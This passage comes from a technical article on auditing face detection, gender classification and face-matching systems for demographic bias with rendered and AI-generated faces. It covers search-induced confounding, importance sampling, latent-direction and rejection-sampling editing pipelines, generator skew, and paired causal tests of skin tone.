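The study also used only one face shape, so the results could reflect something about that face in particular. Its six parameters did not include lighting, which can reverse a gap.

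The range of head angles causes a different problem, because at a yaw of 145 degrees the camera sees mostly the back of the head, and a detector that reports no face there has arguably made no mistake. If the random draws were uniform, 38% of them turned the head more than 90 degrees away from the camera (55/145), so many of the recorded misses may be of this kind. Some of the 221 extra misses may be too, since a search can find misses quickly by turning the head away.

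### How a search can create a false gap

According to the paper, the difference in skin type was visible after 1,000 images with Bayesian optimisation but not with random draws. The researchers took this as a sign that their search was more efficient, but the search itself could also have produced some of the difference.

Suppose a detector misses 90% of faces at extreme angles and 10% of frontal faces, whatever their skin. The search happens to find its first miss on a dark-skinned face at an extreme angle. The Gaussian process now predicts more misses for similar scenes, which means scenes with a similar skin tone as well as a similar angle. The search tests more of them, and the misses continue because of the angle. The final tally might look like this:

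| Invented data | Misses, extreme angles | Misses, frontal | Misses, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker skin | 162 of 180 (90%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 164 of 200 (82%) |
| Lighter skin | 18 of 20 (90%) | 18 of 180 (10%) | 36 of 200 (18%) |

There is a gap of 64 points in the total, but none at either angle. The search has made head angle a confounder, much as hair length was in the photographs of women discussed earlier, but here the auditor's own software caused the imbalance. A kernel with a separate ℓ for each factor can reduce this risk, because the model may then learn that results carry over from one skin tone to another.

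In the 2018 study, skin type probably did matter to these detectors for this head, but the study gives no reliable estimate of how much. Random draws should also have revealed a large effect. They produced 503 misses, and even if these were spread over four services, about 125 each would give the average skin type of the missed faces with a standard error of about 0.03, on the paper's scale from 0 (lightest) to 1 (darkest). The difference did not show up in the random draws, which suggests that it was small or that the search enlarged it. But a search that had merely got stuck near its first miss should have favoured lighter skin for some services and darker skin for others, and all four results pointed the same way.

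### Three remedies

The safest remedy is to use the search only to find where failures occur, then measure the gap on a separate balanced sample. If the search finds many misses in dim light with the head half turned, the auditor samples new scenes of that kind and renders each one in every skin tone.

To compare skin tones fairly, the auditor has to use new scenes rather than those in which the search found failures. Suppose a detector misses 10% of faces in each of two skin tones, for reasons specific to each image. If the auditor takes 100 dark-skinned faces that it missed and re-renders them with light skin, it will miss only about ten. The light-skinned versions seem far easier to detect, but only because the auditor selected scenes in which the detector had missed the dark-skinned version.

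A second remedy is to compare the groups at equal pose, as the middle columns of the table do. This requires no new images, but, as with hair length, it works only if every combination of group and pose appears often enough. In the table, the figure for dark frontal faces is based on only 20 faces.

The third is to reweight the results. Let q(θ) be the probability with which the search chose a scene, and p(θ) its probability in the mix of scenes that the auditor cares about. Then

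error rate ≈ (1/n) × sum over all n tests of [ p(θ)/q(θ) × Loss(s(θ)) ]

Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. Suppose the auditor wants equal numbers of extreme and frontal angles. For darker skin, the search chose extreme angles 90% of the time, so each of those images gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and each frontal image gets 0.5/0.1 = 5:

(162 × 0.56 + 2 × 5) / 200 = (90 + 10) / 200 = 50%

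The same calculation for lighter skin also gives 50%, so the false gap disappears. But each dark frontal image now counts five times, which makes the estimate only about as precise as one from a balanced sample of 72 images, although the auditor used 200.

Reweighting also requires knowing q, the probability that the search would choose each scene. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation doesn't provide this because it always takes the scene with the highest score instead of drawing scenes with known probabilities. Reweighting can't correct for scenes that the search had no chance of choosing.

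### Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks in this kind of testing. The first, *falsification*, is to find any input on which the system fails. The second is to find the failure most likely to occur in use, and the third is to estimate the probability of failure. A demographic gap is a difference between two such probabilities, so an auditor who reports a gap must do the third task. Search methods designed for falsification can estimate these probabilities poorly. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave others unexplored.

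The method of Moss and colleagues addresses all three tasks. They tested a neural network that finds the runway in pictures from an aircraft's camera, using images from the flight simulator X-Plane. They varied the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway, and counted a missed runway as a failure. In each round, their search picks three scenes: one where the model is most uncertain, one on the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one inside a region of predicted failures. For the first two, early rounds favour scenes that are common in real landings, and later rounds search more widely.

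To estimate the failure rate, the researchers use the fitted model to make predictions for a grid of 250,000 scenes and weight each prediction by how often the scene occurs. They assume, for example, that most approaches are within half a degree of the standard 3-degree slope. For systems that can give different answers to the same input, they draw scenes at random in proportion to the search scores, so they know q, the probability of drawing each scene. On test problems with known answers, the method gave more accurate estimates than existing methods and used far fewer tests.

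An auditor could test a face detector in the same way, but would have to specify p. At a passport gate, nearly everyone faces the camera. If 95% of faces there are frontal, the detector in the example above misses 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 14% of travellers in both groups, compared with 50% under the equal mix. If skin affects the results, the choice of p can also change the size of the gap between the groups.

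### Rewarding variety

A search that stays near its first failures may collect hundreds of nearly identical images. McDuff and colleagues tried to prevent this in their 2019 study by changing what the search maximises:

L = (1 − α) · L_c + α · min‖Θᵢ − θ‖

L_c is the usual loss of 0 or 1. The second term is the distance between the new scene θ and the nearest of the earlier finds Θᵢ, so it rewards scenes unlike those already found. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Suppose a near-copy of an earlier find lies at a distance of 0.1 and a very different image at a distance of 1:

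| Value of L | α = 0.2 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copy, classified wrongly | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Very different image, classified correctly | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Very different image, classified wrongly | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With α at 0.2, another near-copy of a known failure is worth far more than a test elsewhere that finds no failure. Raising α to 0.6 reverses that order, so the search moves on even if it finds fewer failures as a result.

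McDuff and colleagues compared this search with random draws on IBM's service, using 400 artificial faces from a learned generator in each run. The search found almost 50% more failures than the random draws. It found the most with α at 0.6, so some exploration increased the number of failures as well as their variety. The caption to the graph that compares the two methods gives α as 1, which under the formula would remove the classifier's errors from the objective, so it may be a misprint.

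A more basic objection is that the space was too small to need a search. The only parameters were race, with four categories, and gender, with two. In the reviews that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper, one reviewer called the search "most likely an overkill" for a parameter vector with only eight possible values. The objection is sound if the aim is to measure bias, because dividing the 400 images equally would have given 50 for each combination of race and gender, and the error rates would have been directly comparable.

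The study's error rates also seem to come from images that the search chose. This barely distorts the error rate within any one of the eight groups, because the search chose only the group and the rest of the face was random. But a pooled error rate, such as the rate for all women, depends on how often the search chose each group of women.

### Later search tools

In *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models*, Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues (2021) rendered pairs of images of the same invented person, one frontal and one in profile, and searched for people whose two images a network would fail to match. Up to 62 parameters controlled the face's shape, texture and pose, far more than Bayesian optimisation usually handles. Their search instead keeps a bell-shaped distribution over all the parameters, draws faces from it, and shifts its centre towards those that are harder for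 the network to match. The network's similarity score falls gradually as pairs get harder, so it can guide the search before the first failure, unlike the output of a detector that gives only yes or no.

One network matched 99% of the pairs in a random sample, but its accuracy under the search was 36%. The second figure is the share of 100 searches, each up to 200 steps long, that found no failure. It would fall further if each search could run for longer. It does not mean that the network fails to recognise 64% of any population.

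There is only weak evidence that the search saved work. With all 62 parameters, it found 51 failures in 12,587 steps, or about four per thousand, while uniform random sampling found one in 1,000 draws. Ruiz and colleagues present this as a fourfold gain, but one failure is too few for a reliable comparison. They also sampled at random from wide bell curves, and the network's accuracy on those draws was 99.3%, or seven failures per thousand, which is a higher failure rate than the search achieved.

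Ruiz and colleagues list long noses, asymmetry, and very pale or very dark skin among the recurring features of the faces that fooled the networks. The list suggests conditions worth testing, but it cannot show that skin colour made matching harder without the success rate for similar faces. The researchers also devised a way to find out how far a failure extends. The software starts from one failing face and tests its neighbours in the parameter space, then the neighbours of each one that fails, until it has mapped the whole connected region of failures. When the search used one shape and one texture parameter, only one of four networks had such a region, although all four had learned from the same photographs.

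*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) is a general tool for this work. Kapoor, who worked on both studies with McDuff, helped develop it. The user supplies 3D models and backgrounds, selects what to vary and chooses a search method, which can be a plain grid. The published tests used household objects, not people, but they show why factors need to vary together. An image classifier usually recognised an orange at double zoom but failed at that zoom against one sunlit mountain background, a failure that testing zoom or background alone would have missed.

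3DB also divides the rendering among many computers. In the main experiments it processed about 100 images per second, although a single image could take 15 seconds. Grids and random draws suit this arrangement because the software can list all the scenes in advance. Basic Bayesian optimisation needs the result from each scene before it can choose the next, though Frazier describes versions that choose several at once. An auditor who has many computers and a copy of the classifier may therefore do better with a large balanced sample, which also gives usable error rates. A guided search is more attractive when a vendor charges for each image or limits the number of requests.

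## Can learned image generators replace rendered models?

McDuff and colleagues tried a learned generator in their 2019 study because building varied 3D models takes time and money. Once trained, a generator can produce more faces than its training photographs contain, and a tester can send these to a company's service instead of photographs of real people.

Their generator was a GAN, which turns a list of random numbers, the *latent code* z, into an image, G(z). Every new code gives a new face, but no single number in the code sets the skin tone the way a setting in a 3D scene does. Testers have worked around this by giving the generator a label, by moving from one code to another in a chosen direction, or by editing finished faces and discarding the failed edits.

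### Asking for a group by label

A *conditional* generator receives a label along with z. McDuff and colleagues trained one on photographs labelled with one of four racial groups and one of two genders. During training, the network that distinguished generated images from real ones also classified each face by group and gender, which pushed the generator towards faces that matched their labels. After training, a tester could specify a South Asian woman and get a different face for each z.

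The photographs came from MS-CELEB-1M, a collection of about 10 million pictures of 100,000 people. The researchers extracted nationality and gender from biographical text online, then chose countries with fairly uniform populations to stand for each racial group:

| Group | Countries | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa | 228 | 135 |
| South Asian | India, Sri Lanka, Pakistan | 162 | 96 |
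| White | Australia | 175 | 121 |
| Northeast Asian | Japan, China, South Korea, Hong Kong | 275 | 175 |

Each group had 2,500 photographs of each gender, and those of South Asian women showed 96 different people. Nationality is also a rough guide to appearance. South Africans made up about two-thirds of the Black group, yet *Gender Shades* included both lighter- and darker-skinned members of the South African parliament.

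Five online workers judged 400 of the generator's faces, 50 for each combination of race and gender. The majority disagreed with the intended gender on seven faces (1.75%). Average quality was 3.39 on a scale from 0 (no identifiable face) to 5 (indistinguishable from a photograph), with no significant difference between groups. The researchers concluded that the images were "reliably conditioned on race and gender". But the workers reportedly judged only gender and quality, so this check provides no evidence that people saw the intended race.

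The researchers then tested the face detection and gender classification services of IBM and a smaller company, SightEngine. The error rates were:

| Group | IBM, face missed | IBM, wrong gender | SightEngine, face missed | SightEngine, wrong gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.9% | 9.00% | 0.00% | 3.39% |
| South Asian | 7.63% | 2.13% | 0.00% | 0.74% |
| Northeast Asian | 3.96% | 20.0% | 0.53% | 5.85% |
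| White | 3.8% | 1.87% | 0.00% | 1.38% |
| All men | 11.3% | 15.8% | 0.21% | 5.14% |
| All women | 2.27% | 0.27% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

IBM's detector missed Black faces more than four times as often as White ones, while its gender classifier did worst on Northeast Asian faces. SightEngine missed no African or South Asian faces and made fewer gender errors on South Asian faces than on any others. Its results don't support the paper's statement that both services failed significantly more often on those two groups.

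Nearly all the gender errors were men classified as women, the reverse of the pattern in *Gender Shades*. The generator may have caused some of these errors. The test scored each answer against the label given to the generator, so if the generator produced a woman when the label was "man", a correct answer counted as an error. If all seven mismatched faces in the check were meant to be men, 3.5% of the men had the wrong label, which is a large part of SightEngine's 5.14% error rate but too little to explain IBM's 15.8%.

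The images were not matched, either. The label fixed race and gender, but everything else depended on the random code, z, and on the features associated with each group in the celebrity photographs. McDuff and colleagues suggested that fringes, make-up or a lack of facial hair might explain the errors on Northeast Asian men. If so, these features were confounders. A tester could keep z the same and change only the label, but the training does not force the hair or pose to stay the same.

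### Moving in a latent direction

Testers can also use latent codes to make matched images, because nearby codes produce similar faces and many attributes change fairly steadily along a straight line through the codes.

Balakrishnan and colleagues found such lines by having people score 5,000 generated faces for attributes such as hair length, age and skin colour. For each attribute j they fitted a linear model:

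score of attribute j ≈ **n**ⱼ · z + bⱼ

The vector **n**ⱼ points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. Adding a multiple of it to the code gives a new image, G(z + λ**n**ⱼ), with more of the attribute if λ is positive and less if it is negative. The researchers generally avoided using a classifier to assign the scores, because its own biases would affect the direction.

The direction for one attribute often changes another. Suppose a code has only two numbers, and the fitted models are:

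hair length = 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂

femininity = z₂

The hair direction is (0.8, 0.6). One step along it raises hair length by 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, but it also raises femininity by 0.6. Balakrishnan and colleagues saw this in their images, where shorter hair came with a more masculine face. Their remedy, *orthogonalisation*, subtracts the part of the hair direction that runs along the femininity direction, (0, 1):

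**v** = (0.8, 0.6) − 0.6 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 0)

Moving along **v** leaves femininity unchanged, but the same change in hair length now takes a move of 1.25 units instead of 1. With more attributes, the software subtracts everything that lies along any combination of the other directions.

Orthogonalisation can hold constant only the attributes that someone has scored, and it relies on accurate linear models. If nobody scored glasses, for example, they may still appear as the hair is made longer. In a test of gender classifiers, Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore had people label the finished images as well. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang and Balakrishnan, 2023) applied a similar approach to face matching.

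### A test of a smile detector

*Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2019) is an earlier study that used latent directions without orthogonalisation. Denton and colleagues trained a GAN and a smile detector on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "heavy makeup" and "young". Another network estimated the latent code of each photograph. For each attribute, the researchers took 800 codes with it and 800 without, and used the direction that best separated the two sets. They balanced each set for smiling and gender so that the make-up direction, for example, would not simply add a smile.

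If f(x) is the detector's score for an image, from 0 (not smiling) to 1 (smiling), its sensitivity to a direction **d** is

average over z of [ f(G(z + **d**)) − f(G(z)) ]

This test does not need a correct label for each face. If the mouth stays the same and the detector's answer changes from "smiling" to "not smiling", one of the two answers must be wrong.

The smile detector's answers changed as Denton and colleagues altered apparent age, make-up, stubble and hair colour, even though the expressions looked constant to the researchers, who had not yet asked other people to confirm this. On real photographs, the detector reported a smile on 19% of unsmiling faces with heavy make-up and on 12% of those without, so make-up may have misled it. But moving in the make-up direction sometimes also lengthened the hair or removed a beard. The researchers could therefore show that the detector reacted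 to the combined changes, but not that it reacted to make-up itself.

They chose not to vary gender. CelebA's "male" label treats gender as a visible yes-or-no fact, and moving images in the direction of that label would have changed many features that celebrities use to signal gender. They advised testers to change observable features, such as facial hair, instead. This makes results easier to interpret, but it doesn't show how much worse a system performs for women as a group.

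### Editing faces and rejecting bad pairs

Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues (2026), in *Counterface*, accepted that many edits fail. They produced far more pairs than they needed and kept only those that passed a set of checks, a method called *rejection sampling*. A pair consists of a face before and after one change, and it had to meet three requirements:

- **Validity:** the edited face looks natural and still shows the same person.
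- **Correctness:** the intended attribute has changed.
- **Specificity:** the other attributes on the researchers' list have not changed, apart from unavoidable cases such as a face mask covering a moustache.

The pipeline had four steps:

1. The language model GPT-4o listed 150 celebrity names for each of eight groups: East Asian, Indian, Black and White men and women. A diffusion model then made six images for each name. Prompts that gave only the group had produced less varied faces.
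2. Two editing programs, SEGA for diffusion images and StyleCLIP for GAN images, added or removed 20 attributes, including sunglasses, beards, heavy make-up and darker skin. This produced 144,000 candidate pairs.
3. One set of programs looked for distortions. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini then reported which attributes each face had. For each attribute and group, the researchers used whichever of the three agreed best with human labels on a small test set.
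4. The software stopped when it had 75 good pairs for a combination of attribute and group.

The finished set, CounterFace, has 11,821 pairs and reached 75 pairs for 153 of the 160 combinations. Another 14,912 pairs were valid and correct but failed on specificity, so more than half of the otherwise successful edits also changed something they should not have.

Success also varied between groups. About 93% of the headband edits on Indian women passed, but only 5% of those on Indian men. When few edits of one type pass for a group, those that do may be unusual in other ways, such as being particularly faint.

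### How good the accepted pairs are

Ramesh and colleagues asked people to judge 1,583 pairs, about half of which the software had accepted. A majority saw the same person in 95% of all pairs. The annotators' answers about attributes supported the software's decision for 84% of the accepted pairs if one annotator's agreement was enough, but for only 63% if a majority had to agree. Of these two figures, the paper's introduction gives only the 84%.

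The check on skin tone was weak for some groups. For East Asian women, the chosen model correctly compared the skin tones of two faces in only 46.7% of cases. The pipeline also checked for changes in skin tone only when the edit was meant to darken or lighten the skin, so a heavy make-up edit could lighten the skin and still pass. An edit could also pass if it altered something that wasn't on the list of checks, such as the width of the nose.

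Newer models have since replaced all three, so a new version of the pipeline could have better checks. The researchers put the total cost of this step at about $650, compared with roughly $6,000 for the human annotation in Balakrishnan and colleagues' study.

### Six face-matching systems

The researchers ran the pairs through two commercial systems, Amazon's AWS Rekognition and Face++, and four open-source ones, AdaFace, MagFace, ArcFace and FaceNet. They set each system's threshold so that it wrongly matched 0.1% of pairs of different generated people. Since every CounterFace pair is meant to show one person, each rejection counts as a false non-match. The false non-match rates for two of the edits were:

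| Group | AWS, sunglasses | AWS, thick beard | AdaFace, sunglasses | AdaFace, thick beard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian men | 24.0% | 24.0% | 39.2% | 32.4% |
| East Asian women | 29.3% | 55.8% | 48.0% | 54.0% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| Black women | 4.0% | 28.0% | 15.1% | 28.4% |
| White men | 2.7% | 2.7% | 9.3% | 2.7% |
| White women | 2.7% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 39.2% |
| Indian men | 2.7% | 4.0% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
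| Indian women | 2.7% | 18.7% | 16.0% | 17.3% |

AWS and AdaFace were the most robust of the six, and each made no errors on more than 100 of the 160 combinations. Face masks and sunglasses caused errors in every system, but scarves and headbands rarely did, except in ArcFace. AWS also made no errors when the edit changed only skin tone. The other five did slightly worse when the edit darkened the skin of White men than when it darkened the skin of other groups.

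A rate of 2.7% is two pairs out of 75, so small differences in the table mean little. The gap between East Asian faces and the rest for AWS with sunglasses is too large to be chance, but its cause is less clear. Ramesh and colleagues think that beards caused problems on East Asian men because few bearded East Asian men appear in the training photographs. The editing program may also have covered more of the face in some groups than in others. The checks would not have detected this, because they recorded only whether sunglasses or a beard was present, not how large or dark it was.

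The study also applies a single threshold to everyone and reports only false non-matches by group, so a low rate does not necessarily mean that the system works well for that group. If a system gives high similarity scores to all pairs of Black men, it will rarely reject two images of the same man, but it will also wrongly match more pairs of different men.

When the researchers changed the threshold to allow a false match rate of 1%, most of the errors disappeared, except those for covered faces and unusual combinations such as beards on women. Network size also affected the error rate. A smaller version of AdaFace failed on 22.7% of the edits that made Indian women bald, compared with 2.7% for the larger version.

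The researchers also repeated the tests with the pairs that had failed the specificity check included. Error rates rose for most combinations, with large increases for facial hair and face coverings. A tester who skipped this check would have attributed errors to a beard when other changes to the face had partly caused them.

### Which people a generator produces

Edits start from faces the generator can make, and generators make some kinds of people far more often than others. Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed that their GAN, StyleGAN2, tended to produce Caucasian-looking faces, like those in its training photographs.

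Newer generators have the same problem. For *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 56,000 faces with eight text-to-image models from Western and Chinese developers. The basic prompt was for a photorealistic portrait of a person facing the camera, with no mention of age, race or gender. In six of the eight models, more than 80% of the faces looked 20 to 39 years old, and most models overrepresented White people relative to the world's population.

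Looking at age, race and gender together showed gaps that were not visible in the totals for each trait. Young Black women made up 1.3% of the faces on average, compared with about 5.3% expected from world population figures, and four models produced none. One model, FLUX, produced 36% women and 8.8% Black people, but only 1.9% young Black women. The classifier FairFace assigned these categories. Its errors make the exact shares uncertain, particularly for age, but the researchers' checks found no errors that could explain gaps this large.

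The language of the prompt can also affect the gender balance of the images. The Chinese model Kolors produced 46% women from English prompts and 0.3% from Chinese ones, although the prompts were gender-neutral in both languages.

Wei and colleagues then added one emotion word to the prompt. The word changed the people as well as their expressions:

| Change in prompt | Share of faces | No emotion | With emotion |
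|---|---|---|---|
| "Angry" | aged 20 to 39 | 80.3% | 40.4% |
| "Angry" | aged 40 to 59 | 7.5% | 53.8% |
| "Disgusted" | White | 49.0% | 81.4% |
| "Disgusted" | Asian | 26.3% | 2.1% |

Sadness, fear, anger and disgust all raised the share of men, while "happy" changed the mix of people least. An auditor who tested an emotion classifier by asking for 1,000 happy people and 1,000 angry ones would mostly be comparing young faces with a much older set. If the classifier did worse on the angry faces, the auditor couldn't tell whether age or expression was responsible.

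### Balanced groups with too little variety

The obvious remedy is to name the group in the prompt and ask for equal numbers. Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026), in *SynthFaces*, tried this with the text-to-image model Flux.2 while building a balanced set of faces, which they intended mainly for training. They measured how far each set of 1,000 faces was from an even mix of ages, races and genders (0 is perfectly even), and how much each face differed on average from the most similar other face in the set:

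| Method | Distance from even mix | Difference from nearest face |
|---|---|---|
| Flux.2, general prompt | 0.891 | 0.257 |
| Flux.2, balanced prompts | 0.101 | 0.201 |
| The researchers' own method | 0.037 | 0.751 |

Balanced prompts largely corrected the proportions, but the faces became more alike. Karpukhin and colleagues did better by training a separate model to choose identities. It picks a point in the space that a face-recognition network uses to tell people apart, and a second model turns that point into a picture.

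Even this method had trouble with rare groups. Near-duplicates were most common in combinations of age and race that were scarce in the training data. After filtering, the researchers kept about 15,000 of 28,000 identities. They warn that groups underrepresented in the image model's training data may still get less varied or lower-quality faces. They also expect subtle differences from real photographs to remain.

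Low variety is especially damaging in a test of face matching. If a generator's 500 older Asian women all look like sisters, a matching system will mistake them for one another more often than it would 500 real women. The generator's lack of variety would then inflate the measured false match rate for older Asian women. In a test of face detection, near-copies would instead make the results look more certain than they are.

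### Rendering and generation compared

| | Rendered images | Learned generators |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The tester sets the skin, head angle, lamps and camera separately | The tester requests a change and must check what else changed |
| Realism | Limited by the 3D parts, with predictable faults such as missing wrinkles | Often close to photographs, with faults that vary from image to image |
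| Variety of people | Limited by the scans, textures and hairstyles available | High for groups common in the training photographs, low for rare ones |
| Source of labels | The scene itself, except for perceived gender and age | Human observers or other models, which make mistakes |

Tests that depend on exact physical settings still need rendered models. For example, to find out whether a detector fails on dark skin in dim light, a tester has to change a lamp's brightness by a known amount without changing the skin. A rendering program can do this, but moving along a generator's latent direction for "darker" may change both the lighting and the skin. Generators are more useful for testing a wide range of hairstyles, make-up and accessories on many different faces, if people check a sample of the image pairs for each group.

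The privacy advantage is also limited because some CounterFace images resemble real people. This is partly why Ramesh and colleagues restrict access to the images.

Realistic sets of faces can still give conflicting results. Ramesh and colleagues ran ArcFace on the smiling faces from Liang and Balakrishnan's project, and it did worst on Black women, with a false non-match rate of 50%. On CounterFace's smiling faces, its error rates were much lower for Black women than for other groups. The two sets used different faces and editing methods, and the earlier set controlled fewer other attributes. A tester with only one set could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which group ArcFace served worst.

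## Does skin tone itself cause the errors?

When a classifier does worse on darker-skinned people, its developer needs to know whether skin tone is the cause. More training photographs of dark skin may help if it is, but may not if the cause is short hair or a lack of make-up. In tests of gender classifiers, changing skin tone alone has had little effect. A test of face matching found clear gaps when it changed each face's apparent race. These findings are compatible because the tasks differ and apparent race involves much more than skin colour.

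### Measuring the effect of one attribute

The *average effect* of an attribute, such as skin tone, hair length or age, is the average change in a classifier's errors when a tester changes only that attribute. For skin tone, it is the experimental gap defined earlier. If all other attributes are equally common in both sets of images, the average effect equals the difference between the two sets' error rates.

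Learned generators rarely keep everything else equal, but if people label the finished images, the tester can use *regression*, which fits a formula that predicts the error from all the labelled attributes together:

error = β₀ + β₁ × (dark skin) + β₂ × (short hair) + …

Each attribute counts as 1 if the face has it and 0 if it doesn't. β₁ is the difference in error rate between dark- and light-skinned faces that are alike in the other labelled attributes. In the invented example, the classifier mislabelled 20% of short-haired women and 5% of long-haired women, whatever their skin tone. The formula fits those data exactly with β₀ = 0.05, β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.15, so hair length accounts for the whole nine-point gap between skin tones.

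Because each answer is either right or wrong, researchers often use *logistic regression*, which predicts the logarithm of the odds of an error. A coefficient of 0.7 multiplies the odds by e^0.7, or about 2, which would raise an error rate from 5% to 9.6%.

Balakrishnan and colleagues give three conditions for reading a regression coefficient as an average effect. The formula must fit the data reasonably well, include every attribute that matters, and exclude any attribute affected by the one under study. To see why the last condition matters, suppose darker skin makes lipstick harder to see, and the classifier relies on lipstick to recognise women. The resulting errors are part of the effect of skin tone, but a regression that adjusts for visible make-up would leave them out of the skin-tone coefficient.

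Matched images also allow a *paired test*, which compares the two versions of each face. Suppose a tester shows a gender classifier 400 faces, each once with light skin and once with dark:

| Invented data | Dark version right | Dark version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Light version right | 348 | 28 |
| Light version wrong | 12 | 12 |

The classifier gets 24 light versions wrong (6%) and 40 dark versions wrong (10%), so the average effect is 4 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether this difference could be chance, based on the 40 faces that the classifier gets wrong in only one version. If skin tone made no difference, about 20 of them should fail only in the dark version, and a split as uneven as 28 to 12 would occur only about 2% of the time. Counting only the 28 faces that failed after darkening would exaggerate the effect, because another 12 failed only in the light version.

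### Eight versions of each face

Balakrishnan and colleagues used matched images to re-examine the main finding of *Gender Shades*, that gender classifiers do worst on darker-skinned women. They took 1,000 starting points in a GAN and moved from each along latent directions to make eight faces, one for each combination of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance.

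For every image, five online workers rated each of eight attributes: gender, age, skin colour, hair length, facial hair, make-up, smiling and how fake the image looked. Workers made 520,000 judgements (13,000 images × 8 attributes × 5 ratings) in about ten hours, including those for the 5,000 faces that the researchers had used to find the directions. The researchers treated the gender ratings as the correct answers when scoring the classifiers.

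They then removed images that looked fake or that fell between the two categories of skin tone, hair length or gender, which left 5,713 of the 8,000. They also removed images of children and teenagers, leaving 5,335, to make a fair comparison with the Pilot Parliaments photographs, which show only adults.

Both classifiers were copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. The researchers trained one on CelebA and the other on FairFace, a set of photographs collected to balance race, gender and age. They avoided commercial products because vendors can change them at any time. On a copy of the Pilot Parliaments photographs, both classifiers did much worse on dark-skinned women than on any other group, as the commercial products had in 2017.

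On the matched faces, changing the skin tone made no consistent difference to the error rates. Among women with longer hair, for example, error rates on light and dark skin did not differ significantly. The classifiers still made more errors on women than on men, and more on women with short hair than on women with longer hair.

A logistic regression with 17 yes-or-no variables gave the same result. Facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age all had significant effects, and skin colour had a negligible one. Errors were generally lowest for young and middle-aged adults, and the classifier trained on CelebA often labelled young boys, including babies, as female.

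The regression assumed that each attribute adds to the error independently. Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that this was a simplification, since the errors for combinations of skin tone and hair length were not the sum of the two separate effects. An attribute's average effect can therefore be negligible even when it has small effects in opposite directions in different combinations.

Removing images also weakened the experiment. If the 29% removed in the first round were spread at random, only about one set in 15 still had all eight faces, so most of the exact matching was lost. The researchers compared whole groups and used regression instead of a paired test. They also removed faces whose gender was ambiguous to people, which are probably the faces classifiers get wrong most often. If darkening the skin made some faces ambiguous, removing them hid part of the effect of skin tone.

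### Unrequested beards and earrings

The generator often gave men beards when the researchers wanted only to lengthen their hair. A beard makes a man easier to recognise as male, so it could offset any errors that long hair caused. Balakrishnan and colleagues think this is probably why long hair seemed not to affect errors for men. But people had rated facial hair, so the regression could account for it.

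The earrings were a worse problem. The generator tended to add them when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman, and a classifier that treats earrings as a sign of a woman would do unusually well on these faces. If dark skin raised the error rate for women by three points and earrings lowered it by three, the test would show no effect of skin tone. The researchers noticed the earrings only after the rating was finished, so they had no earring ratings and the regression could not correct for them.

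### Recolouring photographs

An earlier study, *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2018), avoided the generator's mistakes by editing photographs. It tested IBM's gender classifier on 1,204 portraits from the six parliaments used in *Gender Shades*. By August 2018 the classifier mislabelled 17.5% of the dark-skinned women and 1.5% of the light-skinned women.

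The researchers found that light and dark skin in these portraits differed almost entirely in brightness and hardly at all in hue. They therefore changed only the brightness of the skin pixels, using two methods. The first added or subtracted the same amount everywhere. The second adjusted the whole spread of brightness to match that of another skin, which looked more realistic but took much longer, so they made fewer versions of each face. The classifier gave each face a score from 0 (female) to 1 (male), and anything above 0.5 counted as male:

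| | Uniform shift | Matched spread |
|---|---|---|
| **Dark-skinned women, lightened** | | |
| Score changed by no more than 0.1 | 86.6% | 76.6% |
| Average change (95% interval) | −0.013 to 0.015 | −0.071 to −0.003 |
| Correct only after lightening | 5 of 212 | 9 of 212 |
| **Light-skinned women, darkened** | | |
| Score changed by no more than 0.1 | 96.3% | 92.1% |
| Average change (95% interval) | −0.010 to 0.001 | −0.035 to 0.016 |
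| Wrong only after darkening | 0 of 296 | 2 of 296 |

Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin type alone has a minimal effect. The table mostly supports this, but lightening the skin with the more realistic method shifted the scores of dark-skinned women slightly towards "female". It corrected the labels of nine women, or 4.2% of the group, which is about a quarter of the 16-point gap. The paper doesn't count the dark-skinned women whose labels became wrong after lightening, and subtracting them would make the effect smaller.

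The portraits were also evenly lit, so the study can't show what happens in dim light. And changing the brightness only roughly imitates a different skin tone. But lightening a photograph didn't also add earrings. This study and the one by Balakrishnan and colleagues have different weaknesses, so their shared finding is more credible than if only one had found it.

To look for other causes, Muthukumar and colleagues trained a simpler classifier and searched each portrait for the smallest set of features that still gave the same answer. For women these were mainly the lips, eyes and cheeks, often with visible make-up, and for men the nose and forehead. The researchers suspected that the classifier had learned what women look like from celebrities, mostly of European descent, who were wearing make-up. This evidence is only suggestive for commercial products, because the simpler classifier was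 much less accurate and misclassified 29.5% of dark-skinned women.

### How much hair length explains

Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute the apparent effect of skin tone in the Pilot Parliaments photographs to hair. Short hair is more common among the dark-skinned women there, which makes it a confounder. Muthukumar and colleagues had noticed the same imbalance, and sorted the women by hair length by hand. Converted from accuracy to error rates, their results for IBM's classifier were:

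| | Short hair | Long hair |
|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned women | 25% | 8% |
| Light-skinned women | 10% | 0.5% |

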